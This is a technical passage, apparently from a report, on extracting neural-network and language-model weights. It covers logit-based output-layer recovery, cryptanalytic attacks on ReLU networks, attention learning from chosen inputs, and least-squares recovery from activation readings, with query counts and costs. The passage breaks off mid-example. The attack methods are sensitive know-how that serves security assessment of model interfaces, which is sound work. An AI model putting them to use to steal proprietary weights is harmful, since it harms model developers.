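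Finlayson and colleagues got a less clear result for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 full vectors in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two, and suspected that about 500 corrupted answers had inflated the count. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they suggested a similar number for gpt-3.5-turbo, or more if it is a mixture-of-experts model. These guesses are much less certain than the measurement they are based on. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the width, and Carlini and colleagues tested different versions of the model.

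### What the output layer is worth to an attacker

Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. It cannot generate text without the 80 layers beneath it, and the method cannot recover those because they contain non-linear functions. For the example model, an attacker would have about 2 of the 141 gigabytes, still mixed up by *G*. The width is probably more useful to a competitor, because it gives a rough idea of the model's size.

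Finlayson and colleagues go further and argue that the leak does more good than harm. Each model's logit vectors fill a different space, so customers could use that space to check which model a provider is running. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose developers published many snapshots from its training. A logit vector from one snapshot fitted that snapshot's space but not the spaces of the snapshots just before and after it.

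A customer who regularly queries a commercial model could notice unannounced changes. If the logits change but still lie in the same subspace, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the deeper layers. If the subspace changes too, the output layer has changed. The same test could expose a company that sells access to an open model in breach of the model's licence, although light fine-tuning would avoid detection.

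### From an unknown matrix to an unknown rotation

The attack described so far does not use the final normalisation, which gives every hidden state the same length. Because their lengths are equal, the hidden states lie on a sphere. The output layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, so the logit vectors lie on the surface of an ellipsoid within the space they span. An attacker can use the ellipsoid's shape to work out how *W* stretches the hidden states, which removes much of the uncertainty about *G*.

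Suppose the four-token model had a final normalisation that gave every hidden state (*a*, *b*) a length of one, so that *a*² + *b*² = 1. The first two rows of *W* are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two logits are *x* = *a* and *y* = *a* + *b*. Replacing *a* with *x* and *b* with *y* − *x* gives the equation of an ellipse:

2*x*² − 2*xy* + *y*² = 1

The attacker doesn't know the coefficients 2, −2 and 1, but can find them by solving three linear equations, one from each of three suitable answers. The coefficients form a symmetric matrix with the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which contain the dot products of the rows of *W* with themselves and each other. The first row of *W* therefore has a length of 1, the second has a length of √2, and the attacker recovers the correct angle between them, 45 degrees instead of 37.

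Only a rotation remains unknown, because turning all the rows together changes neither their lengths nor their angles. Logits can't narrow it down any further, because a rotation, unlike an arbitrary *G*, is a symmetry of a normalised transformer. By the definition used here, the attacker has therefore fully recovered the output layer only at this point. (The learned factors of the final normalisation end up merged into *W*, which makes no difference to the output.)

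Carlini and colleagues made this work on Pythia-14M, a very small open model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta studied it in more detail in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) and concluded that it is impractical for large models. An ellipsoid in *d* dimensions has about *d*²/2 coefficients, and the attacker needs one logit vector for each. For the example model, that is 33.6 million logit vectors instead of 8,192.

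Each vector requires about *d* measured logits, which brings the number of queries to the order of *d*³. The prompts must also get longer, because there are only 128,256 different prompts of one token, and this adds a factor of log *d* to the cost. At four logits per query, the example model would take about 69 billion queries. The 2025 paper gives these prices, calculated from OpenAI's rates in September of that year:

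| Model | Width | Logit vectors needed | Price of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, if it cost as much as GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

For babbage-002, the last step would cost nearly ninety times the $12 that Carlini and colleagues estimated for recovering the layer up to *G*.

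After collecting the answers, the attacker must solve for the coefficients. Solving *n* linear equations by the standard method takes about *n*³ operations. Since *n* is roughly proportional to the square of the model's width *d*, the time grows as *d*⁶, and doubling the width makes the calculation take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on 64 processors for widths between 8 and 256. From these timings, they estimated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn that such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide.

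A wealthy attacker could use far more than 64 processors. The computation takes about 4 × 10²² operations (33.6 million cubed), which a cluster sustaining 10¹⁷ operations per second would finish in four or five days. Memory is a harder problem, because the table of equations would have 10¹⁵ entries and fill about 9 petabytes. When Finlayson and colleagues tried the simplest fitting method on small models, it sometimes returned a surface that was not an ellipsoid. The method that avoids this needs similar time and memory. The attack on a large model therefore looks extremely expensive but not impossible, and a research interface that returned full logits would remove most of the query cost. However, the attacker would gain only another 33.6 million numbers, or 0.05 per cent of the example model.

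Finlayson and colleagues want to use this difficulty to prove where an output came from. Anyone who has recovered *W̃* can invent logit vectors that lie in the right space, but placing them on the ellipsoid requires knowing its shape. In a test with four open models, each model's vectors lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipsoid than to any other. A provider could give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could check whether the model had produced a disputed answer. This would work only if the user had received the logprobs.

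### What commercial interfaces return now

The cheap version of the attack no longer works on the services that Carlini and colleagues tested. They notified the affected providers in December 2023. In their summary of the work, they report that Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period and that OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited the combined use of logit bias and logprobs. At OpenAI, logit bias no longer affected the logprobs that the API returned. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

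Later papers disagree about how many providers still return logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that did, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14 providers in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* and found that all but one returned logprobs or planned to. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) mention in passing in *What do your logits know?* that many interfaces to frontier models return the top 20 logprobs.

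The three papers disagree partly because they count different things. Li and Wang include companies such as Together AI that host open models, whose weights are already public, and they count features that providers have only planned. They are also interested in scores for generated tokens, which are of little use for recovering the output layer. Finlayson and colleagues do not define a major provider. Fedzechkina and colleagues study what logits reveal about a user's image, and the number 20 is only a setting in their experiment. These differences do not fully explain the disagreement, so it remains uncertain how many developers of secret models return logprobs today. Access differs between models of the same company, so the documentation for a particular model is a better guide than any of these papers.

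Whether the user can choose which tokens to measure matters more for the output layer. Suppose an interface to the example model returns the top 20 logprobs but has no logit bias. Each new prompt adds a hidden state with 8,192 unknown entries but only 20 equations, so the linear method fails however many prompts the attacker sends. With logit bias, the attacker can measure all 128,256 logits for the same hidden state. This gives far more equations than the 8,192 unknowns, and the surplus equations reveal the output layer.

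The slower methods still work when an API offers logit bias but not logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI's API let users find the logprob of any token through logit bias, using the approach of Morris and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues suspect that other settings could also leak logits, such as unrestricted control over temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is.

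## What queries alone can recover beneath the output layer

The output-layer attack leaves 69.5 billion of the example model's weights unrecovered because it cannot handle non-linear layers. But in small networks of an older type, the non-linear function has allowed researchers to recover every layer from inputs and outputs alone.

### How a crease reveals a neuron's weights

These networks have no attention. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer below, adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU. Take a network with inputs *x* and *y* and two neurons:

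*f*(*x*, *y*) = 4 · ReLU(*x* + 2*y* − 3) + ReLU(−*x* + *y* + 5)

A neuron is on when its weighted sum plus bias is positive and off otherwise. The output is a linear function of the input as long as no neuron switches on or off. An input at which a neuron switches, so that the slope changes abruptly, is called a critical point.

Suppose the attacker keeps *y* at 0 and increases *x*. The output falls by 1 per unit until *x* = 3, then rises by 3 per unit. Jagielski and colleagues find the crease quickly by measuring the slope at both ends of an interval, using pairs of nearby queries, and extending the two lines until they meet. For the interval from *x* = 0 to *x* = 4, the lines are 5 − *x* and 3*x* − 7, which meet at *x* = 3 with a value of 2. A query there returns 2, so the interval probably contains only one crease. If the interval ended at *x* = 6, it would also contain the second neuron's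 crease at *x* = 5. The lines would meet at *x* = 3.4 with a value of 1.6, but the network would return 3.2, so the attacker would know to try a shorter interval.

Next, the attacker measures how the slope changes across the crease in each direction. At (3, 0) it goes from −1 to 3 in the *x* direction and from 1 to 9 in the *y* direction, changes of 4 and 8. The second neuron is on throughout, so its contribution cancels, and the first neuron's weights must be in the ratio 1 to 2. Its bias on the same scale is −3, since the neuron's input is zero at (3, 0). The true scale remains unknown, but the attacker doesn't need it, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its output weight by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged.

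The sign does matter, because the neuron 4 · ReLU(−*x* − 2*y* + 3) has the same crease and change in slope as the real neuron but is on where the real one is off. To tell them apart, the attacker moves the input in a direction that affects only the neuron being tested. Increasing *x* and *y* equally leaves −*x* + *y* unchanged, so the second neuron's output stays the same. The network returns 2 at (3, 0), which is on the crease. It also returns 2 on one side, at (2, −1), but 14 on the other, at (4, 1), so the real neuron is on at (4, 1). Once the attacker knows every neuron in the layer, they can find the output weights by solving linear equations.

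### From one hidden layer to eight

Jagielski and colleagues used this method on handwritten-digit classifiers with one layer of neurons. Recovering a network with 12,500 weights took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. Recovering one with 100,000 weights took 1.2 million queries, and the copy's label differed from the original's on two images. The first layer's weights were accurate to 23 bits on average, but about one slope measurement in 10,000 failed and left a badly wrong weight.

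Deeper networks have creases from several layers, and an attacker can't directly set the inputs to the inner ones. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the problem like breaking a cipher whose secret key is the weights. A first-layer neuron has a straight crease because its input is the same weighted sum everywhere, while a deeper neuron's crease bends wherever an earlier neuron switches. Measurements at different points on the creases therefore agree on the weights only when the points belong to the same first-layer neuron, so the attacker can identify that layer.

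After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs for any input and attack the second layer. They move the input slightly in many random directions, calculate how the first layer's outputs change, and solve linear equations for a second-layer neuron's weights. About half the first-layer neurons are off at any point, and the weights attached to them can't be measured there, so the attacker combines measurements from several critical points. Small errors grow from layer to layer. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which was enough to ruin the recovery of the third. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov added a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits before the attack moves to the next layer.

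The table compares the two methods. Its first column gives the number of inputs, neurons in each layer and outputs.

| Network | Weights | Method | Queries | Largest error in any weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2019 | 1.2 million | 0.29 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2020 | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2020 | 370,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2020 | 230,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

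Each query returned one number, so counting equations gives a minimum of about one query per weight. The 2020 method used between 30 and 200 queries per weight.

The deeper networks in the table are tiny because of the sign problem. In an inner layer, the attacker usually can't change one neuron's input without changing the others, so Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of signs. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, but a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

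*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) gives a way to avoid this search. Starting from a critical point, the attacker nudges the input both ways along a direction that changes the target neuron's input a lot and the other neurons' inputs only a little. The nudge that turns the neuron on usually changes the output more, because ReLU blocks the neuron's change when it is off. A single test can mislead, but 200 critical points per neuron were enough to get the signs right in most layers, and other methods handled the first and last layers.

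The researchers tested this on an image classifier with eight layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment covered only the signs, however. They relied on the 2020 method for the rest of the attack and did not demonstrate a complete recovery of this network.

### Recovery from labels alone

Jagielski and colleagues wrote that their attack would fail if the interface returned only the most likely label. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) showed that, in principle, this restriction does not prevent extraction. An attacker can take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them to find the boundary where the label changes. The boundary is made up of flat pieces that meet at bends where a neuron switches on or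 off, so the attacker can use these bends in place of the creases in the output.

"Polynomial time" means the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute that hard-label extraction always runs in polynomial time. A neuron that is almost always on rarely produces a bend, and one such neuron can stop the attack. Finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They propose working out the missing weights from the next layer instead.

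*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) built on that idea to recover networks with four and six layers of 16 neurons each. The attack found every neuron except those that were always or almost always off. The copies matched the originals' labels on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sped up the slowest step of the label-only attack by several orders of magnitude and extended the method to LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

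### Why the attacks fail on language models

Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why nobody can use these attacks on a production language model.

The first is that language models take tokens as input. To measure a slope, the attacker has to compare two inputs that differ by perhaps a millionth, but the example model accepts only 128,256 different tokens at each position, with no inputs between them.

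Production models also use activation functions other than ReLU. The example model uses SiLU, a smooth function without ReLU's sharp bend at zero. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered ReLU the only assumption their attack could not drop, but said that all the best models of 2020 used it or close relatives. Language models have since moved away from it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks the gated type of block found in Llama models, but only when the attacker can feed vectors directly into the block and read its output.

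Attention, normalisation and residual connections also complicate extraction. Attention multiplies token vectors together, and normalisation divides the hidden state by its own size, so the output has no flat regions even if the feed-forward blocks use ReLU. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assume that the network has no residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

Then there is scale. The example model has nearly 60,000 times as many weights as the eight-layer image classifier.

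The last reason is that production interfaces return numbers with limited precision. Most of the ReLU attacks that use numerical outputs assume 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 decimal digits. A common 16-bit format represents numbers near 2 only in steps of about 0.016. In the two-neuron network above, moving *x* by a millionth changes the output by at most 0.000004, and rounding to 16 bits would hide that change.

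An interface's developer controls only two of these obstacles, the restriction to token inputs and the limited precision of outputs. A research tool removes both if it accepts embedding vectors, as one of the functions RAND would allow does, and returns unrounded numbers. The other obstacles depend on the model and on the quality of the attacks, which have improved. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), for example, presents an attack that does not require the attacker to know the network's architecture in advance.

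### Learning attention from chosen vectors

Attention is easier to recover than a ReLU layer in one simplified case. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, study a single attention head that takes a sequence of vectors and returns one number. They combine the query and key matrices into one matrix *W*, and the value matrix and output weights into one vector *v*. The score of each vector *x*ᵢ against the last one, *x*_N, is then *x*ᵢᵀ*W x*_N. Softmax turns these scores into proportions, and the output is the sum of the numbers *x*ᵢ · *v* weighted by those proportions.

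If the attacker sends a single vector, its proportion is always 1, so the output is simply *x* · *v*. For vectors of length *d*, *d* such queries reveal *v*. The attacker then sends pairs of vectors to find *W*. Suppose *d* = 2 and the attacker knows that *v* = (2, 1). They send (2, 0) followed by (1, 0). On their own, these vectors would give 4 and 2. If the output is 3.5, the first vector must have a proportion of 0.75. With two vectors, that proportion depends only on the difference between their scores, which is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. The scores are 2*W*₁₁ and *W*₁₁, which differ by *W*₁₁, so *W*₁₁ ≈ 1.10.

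Every pair gives one linear equation about *W*, so *d*² suitable pairs are enough to recover it. At the example model's width, that is about 67 million queries. Real heads require fewer queries because their query and key vectors are short. In the example model, these vectors have 128 entries each, so the combined matrix *W* has rank at most 128 and about 2.1 million free parameters. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed then grows with *d* times the rank instead of *d*², though they don't specify the constant factor.

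The attack also extends to an attention head followed by a ReLU feed-forward block without biases. An input of a single vector bypasses attention, leaving an ordinary ReLU network for the attacker to solve with another method. To isolate attention, the attacker sends a sequence and then the same sequence with every sign reversed. The attention proportions stay the same, because both vectors in each score change sign, but the input to the feed-forward block is reversed. Since ReLU(*t*) − ReLU(−*t*) = *t*, subtracting the second answer from the first removes the ReLU non-linearity. Recovering the whole block still requires a method for the ReLU part, and existing methods work only under extra conditions.

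Rounded answers make recovery harder. If one vector's proportion is 0.9999, an error of just 0.00005 can change the inferred score difference from 9.2 to 9.9. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by scaling the vectors so that the proportions stay between about 0.38 and 0.62, but their guarantee still requires very precise answers. For a width of 8,192, a matrix *W* whose squared entries add up to at most 4, and a vector *v* whose smallest non-zero entry is 0.01, their formula requires answers accurate to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to recover *W* with a total error of 0.1. Less precise answers might also work, because the formula gives only a sufficient condition. Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that, under stronger assumptions about *v*, the signs of the outputs alone are enough to approximate *W*.

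With several attention heads, queries cannot always determine the weights. Suppose two heads have the same *W*, and their value vectors are 0.3*b* and 0.7*b*. Changing these to 0.5*b* each leaves every output the same, so no query can reveal the original split. No algorithm can therefore guarantee recovery of every possible set of weights, but the heads of a trained model may still be recoverable, since two of them are unlikely to have exactly the same *W*. An attacker also wouldn't need the original split, because either one gives a working copy. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the weights are uniquely determined if the heads work in mutually perpendicular subspaces, but leave an algorithm for multiple heads to future work. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) addresses that problem.

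All these proofs assume the attacker can choose any vectors as input. They also cover only a single layer without normalisation or residual connections, while the example model has 80 layers with 64 heads each. The results are therefore more relevant to an interface that exposes individual layers than to one that accepts text.

### Weights that no input uses

In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, the independent researcher Khilar (2026) argues instead that the output-layer attack stops after one layer because the outputs don't contain most of the information about the weights below, and that a better algorithm therefore couldn't recover them.

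The argument is based on a toy model with a hidden width of 64 and a feed-forward block of 32 neurons. The block's first matrix has 2,048 weights, 64 for each neuron, but the vectors that enter it fill only eight of the 64 dimensions. Changing a neuron's weights in the other 56 directions has no effect, because the inputs are always zero there. That leaves 56 × 32 = 1,792 free parameters, or 87.5 per cent of the matrix. When Khilar made a large change in these directions, the logits changed by no more than about 10⁻¹⁴. Adding two identical neurons with opposite outgoing weights also left the outputs unchanged, so the outputs did not determine even the number of neurons.

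The 87.5 per cent figure follows from the choice of eight dimensions out of 64. GPT-2 Small's final hidden states filled 757 of 768 dimensions at ordinary precision, and by the same calculation, inputs like these would leave only 1.4 per cent of a matrix free. LLaMA 65B's final hidden states filled all 8,192 dimensions, which would leave none of the matrix free. Hidden states in earlier layers may fill fewer dimensions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect anything close to 87.5 per cent in a real model.

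Even a share that high would help the attacker, who could make a working copy of the toy model by setting the 1,792 free parameters to zero and finding only the other 256. The copy would behave identically on every input the model can receive. The free parameters probably hold no learned knowledge either. A weight matrix's gradient is built from the vectors that enter it, so training would not adjust the weights in directions those vectors never use. The free parameters could start to matter if the attacker retrained the layers below and new kinds of vectors reached the block, but their original values would be no more useful than arbitrary ones.

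Some weights may affect the model's output only on inputs the attacker hasn't tried. A copy built from English prompts could fail in another language, or miss a behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers. The attacker could in principle recover these weights, but would first have to find inputs that use them.

Khilar's argument doesn't explain why nobody, including Khilar, has recovered the remaining 256 parameters, which do affect the outputs. Khilar leaves open whether a similar limit holds for realistic models. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by Charles Fefferman that perfect knowledge of the outputs of a network with sigmoids, a smooth activation function, determines its layout and weights up to trivial changes. So the outputs of a deep, smooth network can still determine its weights, though calculating them may be infeasible.

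The difficulty of that calculation depends partly on how freely the attacker can choose inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues also cite a result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that, given only a fixed list of inputs and outputs, even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits the list is NP-complete. This means no efficient method is known. The ReLU attacks avoid this problem because the attacker picks each input. A language model's user can choose any text, but has only indirect control over the vectors that reach the model's inner layers.

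## Hidden activations and layer-by-layer recovery

An interface built for interpretability research can return the vectors that enter and leave a language model's inner layers. These give an attacker the input and output of each weight matrix, so they can solve for the matrices one by one with ordinary linear regression instead of having to recover 80 layers at once.

### Solving for one matrix at a time

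Take a neuron that computes a weighted sum of two inputs, with unknown weights *a* and *b*. For one token the interface returns the inputs (1, 2) and the sum 1, and for another it returns the inputs (2, 1) and the sum 5. This gives the attacker two equations:

*a* + 2*b* = 1

2*a* + *b* = 5

The only solution is *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. A third token with the inputs (3, 3) would return 6, which the attacker could already predict because (3, 3) is the sum of the first two inputs. The attacker learns something new only from independent tokens, meaning tokens whose vectors are not weighted sums of the others.

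Every other neuron in the layer has its own two weights but receives the same inputs, so the same two tokens are enough to recover those weights too. Recovering a matrix with *d* inputs therefore takes *d* tokens whose input vectors are linearly independent, however many outputs the matrix has.

For a whole matrix *W*, the attacker writes the inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*, so that *Y* = *W X*. Rounded readings never fit perfectly, so the attacker collects more tokens than necessary and chooses the *W* with the smallest total squared error. This is the method of least squares, and it has a formula:

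*W* = *Y X*ᵀ(*X X*ᵀ)⁻¹

Evaluating the formula for one of the large feed-forward matrices in the example model takes a few trillion multiplications, which a single GPU can do in seconds.

Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finite Probes Suffice* that this method recovers the weights and biases of almost any network of fully connected layers if its activation function is smooth and never gives the same output for two different values. The attacker can invert such a function, which leaves linear equations for every layer. The number of inputs only has to exceed the width of the widest layer. For a network with 1,000-dimensional inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, which has about 10 million weights and biases, 1,001 inputs are enough to recover every layer. The extra input is needed because each neuron has a bias as well as its 1,000 weights.

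For someone who reads only the final outputs, their guarantee requires 20 million inputs. Even then it establishes only that the answers determine the function, and gives no practical way to calculate the weights. With ReLU there is no such guarantee at all. For any list of inputs fixed in advance, Sarangi and colleagues construct two different ReLU networks that agree on the whole list. (Their own aim is harmless. They want to predict properties of a network, such as its accuracy, from its responses.)

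Reading every layer's activations also keeps errors in one recovered layer from affecting the recovery of the next. In the query-only attacks on ReLU networks, errors grew with depth because the attacker had to calculate each layer's inputs from the layers already recovered. When the inputs come from the model itself, layer 80 is no harder to recover than layer 1, and the attacker can solve the layers in any order. Small errors still accumulate when the attacker runs the finished copy, because each layer receives the slightly wrong output of the layer before.

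One less informative kind of internal reading doesn't offer this advantage. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes a side-channel attack that detects when a neuron's value crosses certain thresholds in the activation function's code. To push a deeper neuron's value towards a threshold, the attacker must first recover all the earlier layers and work backwards through them. Some thresholds may be unreachable because a sigmoid only outputs values between 0 and 1, which limits the inputs to the next layer.

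### Which readings give away which weights

An activation reading exposes only the weight matrices next to it, so where the interface takes readings matters as much as how many it takes. The table gives the minimum number of independent tokens needed for recovery in the example model. These figures are calculated from the model's dimensions, not measured in experiments.

| What the interface returns | What linear algebra recovers | Independent tokens | Weights, in billions |
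|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden state | The embedding matrix | 128,256 (each token once) | 1.05 |
| Queries, keys and values, with the vector that enters attention | The query, key and value matrices | 8,192 | 6.7 |
| Weighted sums of the values, with the output of attention | The fourth attention matrix | 8,192 | 5.4 |
| Neuron values before the activation function, with the vector that enters the block | Both matrices that expand the vector | 8,192 | 37.6 |
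| Neuron values after the activation function and scaling, with the output of the block | The matrix back to the hidden width | 28,672 | 18.8 |
| Final hidden state and logits | The output layer | 8,192 | 1.05 |
| Attention scores, with the vector that enters attention | Only the product of the query and key matrices | 16,383, if scores don't depend on position | |
| Hidden states before and after each layer | No matrix directly | At least 104,448 | |

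A user can read the embedding matrix directly from the first hidden states, without algebra, because each one is a row of the matrix. Sending every token in the vocabulary once recovers the whole matrix.

An attacker who can read the final hidden state as well as the logits no longer has to deal with the unknown matrix *G* that limited the attack on logits. In the four-token model, the second token had the logits 2 and 1 for the first two prompts. If the attacker also reads the hidden states (1, 1) and (2, −1), the token's two weights must satisfy *a* + *b* = 2 and 2*a* − *b* = 1, so both are 1. The hidden states are in the developer's own coordinates, so the attacker also avoids the unknown rotation that logits can never reveal.

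*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin et al., 2021) describes an attack from the same starting position on models with a public body and a private classification layer. "Grey-box" means that the attacker already knows part of the model.

In the feed-forward block, the attacker's task is easier if the interface reads the neurons before the activation function, when each value is a plain weighted sum. Afterwards, the attacker has to undo the function, and the example model's SiLU can give the same output for two inputs, as when −0.5 and −2.5 both become about −0.19. Positive outputs have only one possible input, so the attacker could discard the tokens that give a negative value, but would then need to collect more tokens.

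The example model makes this harder still by multiplying the SiLU output by a second weighted sum. If the interface returns only the product, each neuron has 16,384 unknown weights in a non-linear equation. The attacker can still fit each neuron separately, which is a far smaller problem than fitting the whole block. The product also gives them what they need to solve for the matrix that follows it.

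Queries, keys and values are also weighted sums, so an attacker can recover their matrices in the same way. Llama models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. An attacker who reads them after this rotation can reverse it, because the angles are part of the architecture.

Attention scores reveal less. A score is the dot product of one token's query and another token's key, so it depends on the query and key weight matrices only through their product. A head with a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 gives the same scores as one with weights of 1 and 6. As with other symmetries, the attacker doesn't need to know which pair the model uses, because both produce the same outputs.

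Without the rotation, the attacker could find the product from a single prompt of 16,383 tokens. From the 8,192nd token onwards, every token has scores against a full set of 8,192 independent tokens. A regression on those scores gives the token's vector multiplied by the unknown product. After 8,192 such tokens, a second regression gives the product. With the rotation, the product changes with the distance between two tokens, so the attacker needs far more scores or a non-linear fit.

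Sarangi and colleagues assume that the user can choose the input vectors and sees only the output of each attention layer. They study stacks of attention layers without feed-forward blocks or normalisation. With *h* heads and a width of *d*, they prove that the outputs for *d*(2*h* + 1) + 1 suitable inputs determine what every layer computes in almost any such stack. At the example model's dimensions, that is 1.06 million inputs of at most 129 vectors each. The result is a theorem about a simplified model, not a tested attack.

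If an interface returns only the hidden states between layers, the attacker can collect a lot of data but can't treat recovering the weights as a linear problem, because each layer includes a softmax and SiLU. Each token gives 8,192 equations per layer, and a layer has 856 million weights, so the attacker needs at least 104,448 tokens to have as many equations as weights. The attacker then has to fit the attention part and the feed-forward block together, by training a copy of the layer on the recorded inputs and outputs. (If the interface also returns the hidden state halfway through the layer, the attacker can fit the two parts separately.) Fitting one layer is much easier than imitating 80 layers from text, and a good fit could replace the layer in a working copy of the model, but this would still be functional copying.

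### A single prompt for the whole example model

Each of the two expanding matrices in a feed-forward block has 235 million weights, so one such matrix per layer adds up to 18.8 billion weights across the 80 layers. To recover one of them in every layer, the attacker reads 28,672 neuron values per layer for about 8,200 tokens. At 16 bits per value, these take up 38 gigabytes, the same as the weights, because the attacker needs as many tokens as the matrix has columns. The vectors that enter the blocks add 11 gigabytes. The attacker can reuse those vectors to recover the second expanding matrix, which requires another 38 gigabytes of neuron values.

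The matrix that leads back to the hidden width requires the most tokens, because it has 28,672 inputs. An attacker who reads everything in the first six rows of the table therefore needs 28,672 independent tokens for the layers, plus one reading of each vocabulary token for the embedding. The readings total about 305 gigabytes, a little over twice the size of the model. The tokens for the layers fit into one prompt of perhaps 21,000 English words, which could in principle expose every weight in the 80 layers.

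This is a calculation, and no published experiment seems to have rebuilt a full language model from activation readings. In the nearest work, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), an attacker recovers a language model's attention and feed-forward matrices layer by layer from a system with protected hardware, but starts with a scrambled copy of the weights. The algebra is hardly in doubt, but the real number of tokens needed could be much larger if the readings are imprecise or the activations vary little.

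### Why similar activations raise the number of tokens

Suppose a neuron has the weights 3 and 2, and the attacker reads its output for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). These inputs are linearly independent, so the exact outputs, 3 and 3.02, would determine both weights. But if the interface rounds to one decimal place, it returns 3.0 both times, and the attacker concludes that the second weight is 0. With the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), rounding would not change the outputs, and the attacker would recover both weights.

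The first pair of inputs is poorly conditioned. In least squares, the error in a weight along some direction is roughly the rounding error divided by the product of √*N* and the typical size of the inputs in that direction, where *N* is the number of tokens. If the inputs vary a hundred times less in one direction than in the others, the attacker needs 10,000 times as many tokens to recover the weights equally accurately in that direction.

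Recovery requires some extra tokens even when the inputs are well spread. With exactly 8,192 random vectors, some mixture of them will be close to zero by chance, which magnifies the errors in the same way. Using twice as many tokens largely fixes this and brings the total for the example model to about 600 gigabytes.

How unevenly a large model's activations spread across dimensions has to be measured. In Khilar's toy model, the inputs to the first matrix span only eight of 64 dimensions. After one non-linear block, the hidden states span 40, because each of the block's 32 neurons can add a direction. A matrix in the next layer would therefore be exposed along 40 of its 64 input directions. So non-linear functions can help an attacker who reads activations, even though they are the main obstacle for one who sees only outputs.

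The attacker can also choose varied text, such as a mixture of languages, code and random tokens. The model hardly uses the directions that remain poorly measured, so errors there do little harm to a copy that runs on similar text.

### Inserting vectors and measuring curvature

Chosen-activation access eliminates poor conditioning. If an attacker can insert a vector just before a matrix and read the values just after it, they can insert a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else, and the output is the first column of the matrix. Repeating this for all 8,192 positions recovers the whole matrix without regression. If a normalisation step comes in between, it rescales the vector by an amount the attacker can calculate.

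Insertion also allows an attack when the interface returns only the output of a whole feed-forward block, without neuron values. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) describes such an attack, developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU lack the crease that the ReLU attacks look for, so this attack measures how the block's output curves.

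Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes, and the attacker can estimate it from three nearby queries. For *f*(*x*) = *x*² at *x* = 3, with steps of 0.1, the estimate is:

(*f*(3.1) − 2*f*(3) + *f*(2.9)) / 0.1² = (9.61 − 18 + 8.41) / 0.01 = 2

For a function of two inputs, *x* and *y*, the Hessian is a symmetric 2×2 matrix containing the curvatures along *x*, along *y* and across both. A neuron that acts on *x* + 2*y* has a Hessian proportional to the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Each row is a multiple of the neuron's weights, (1, 2). For a neuron that acts on 3*x* − *y*, the Hessian is proportional to the matrix with rows (9, −3) and (−3, 1), which are multiples of (3, −1).

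The attacker sees only mixtures, because every output of the block adds up all the neurons with different weights. Suppose the first output adds the two neurons, and the second takes twice the first neuron minus the second neuron:

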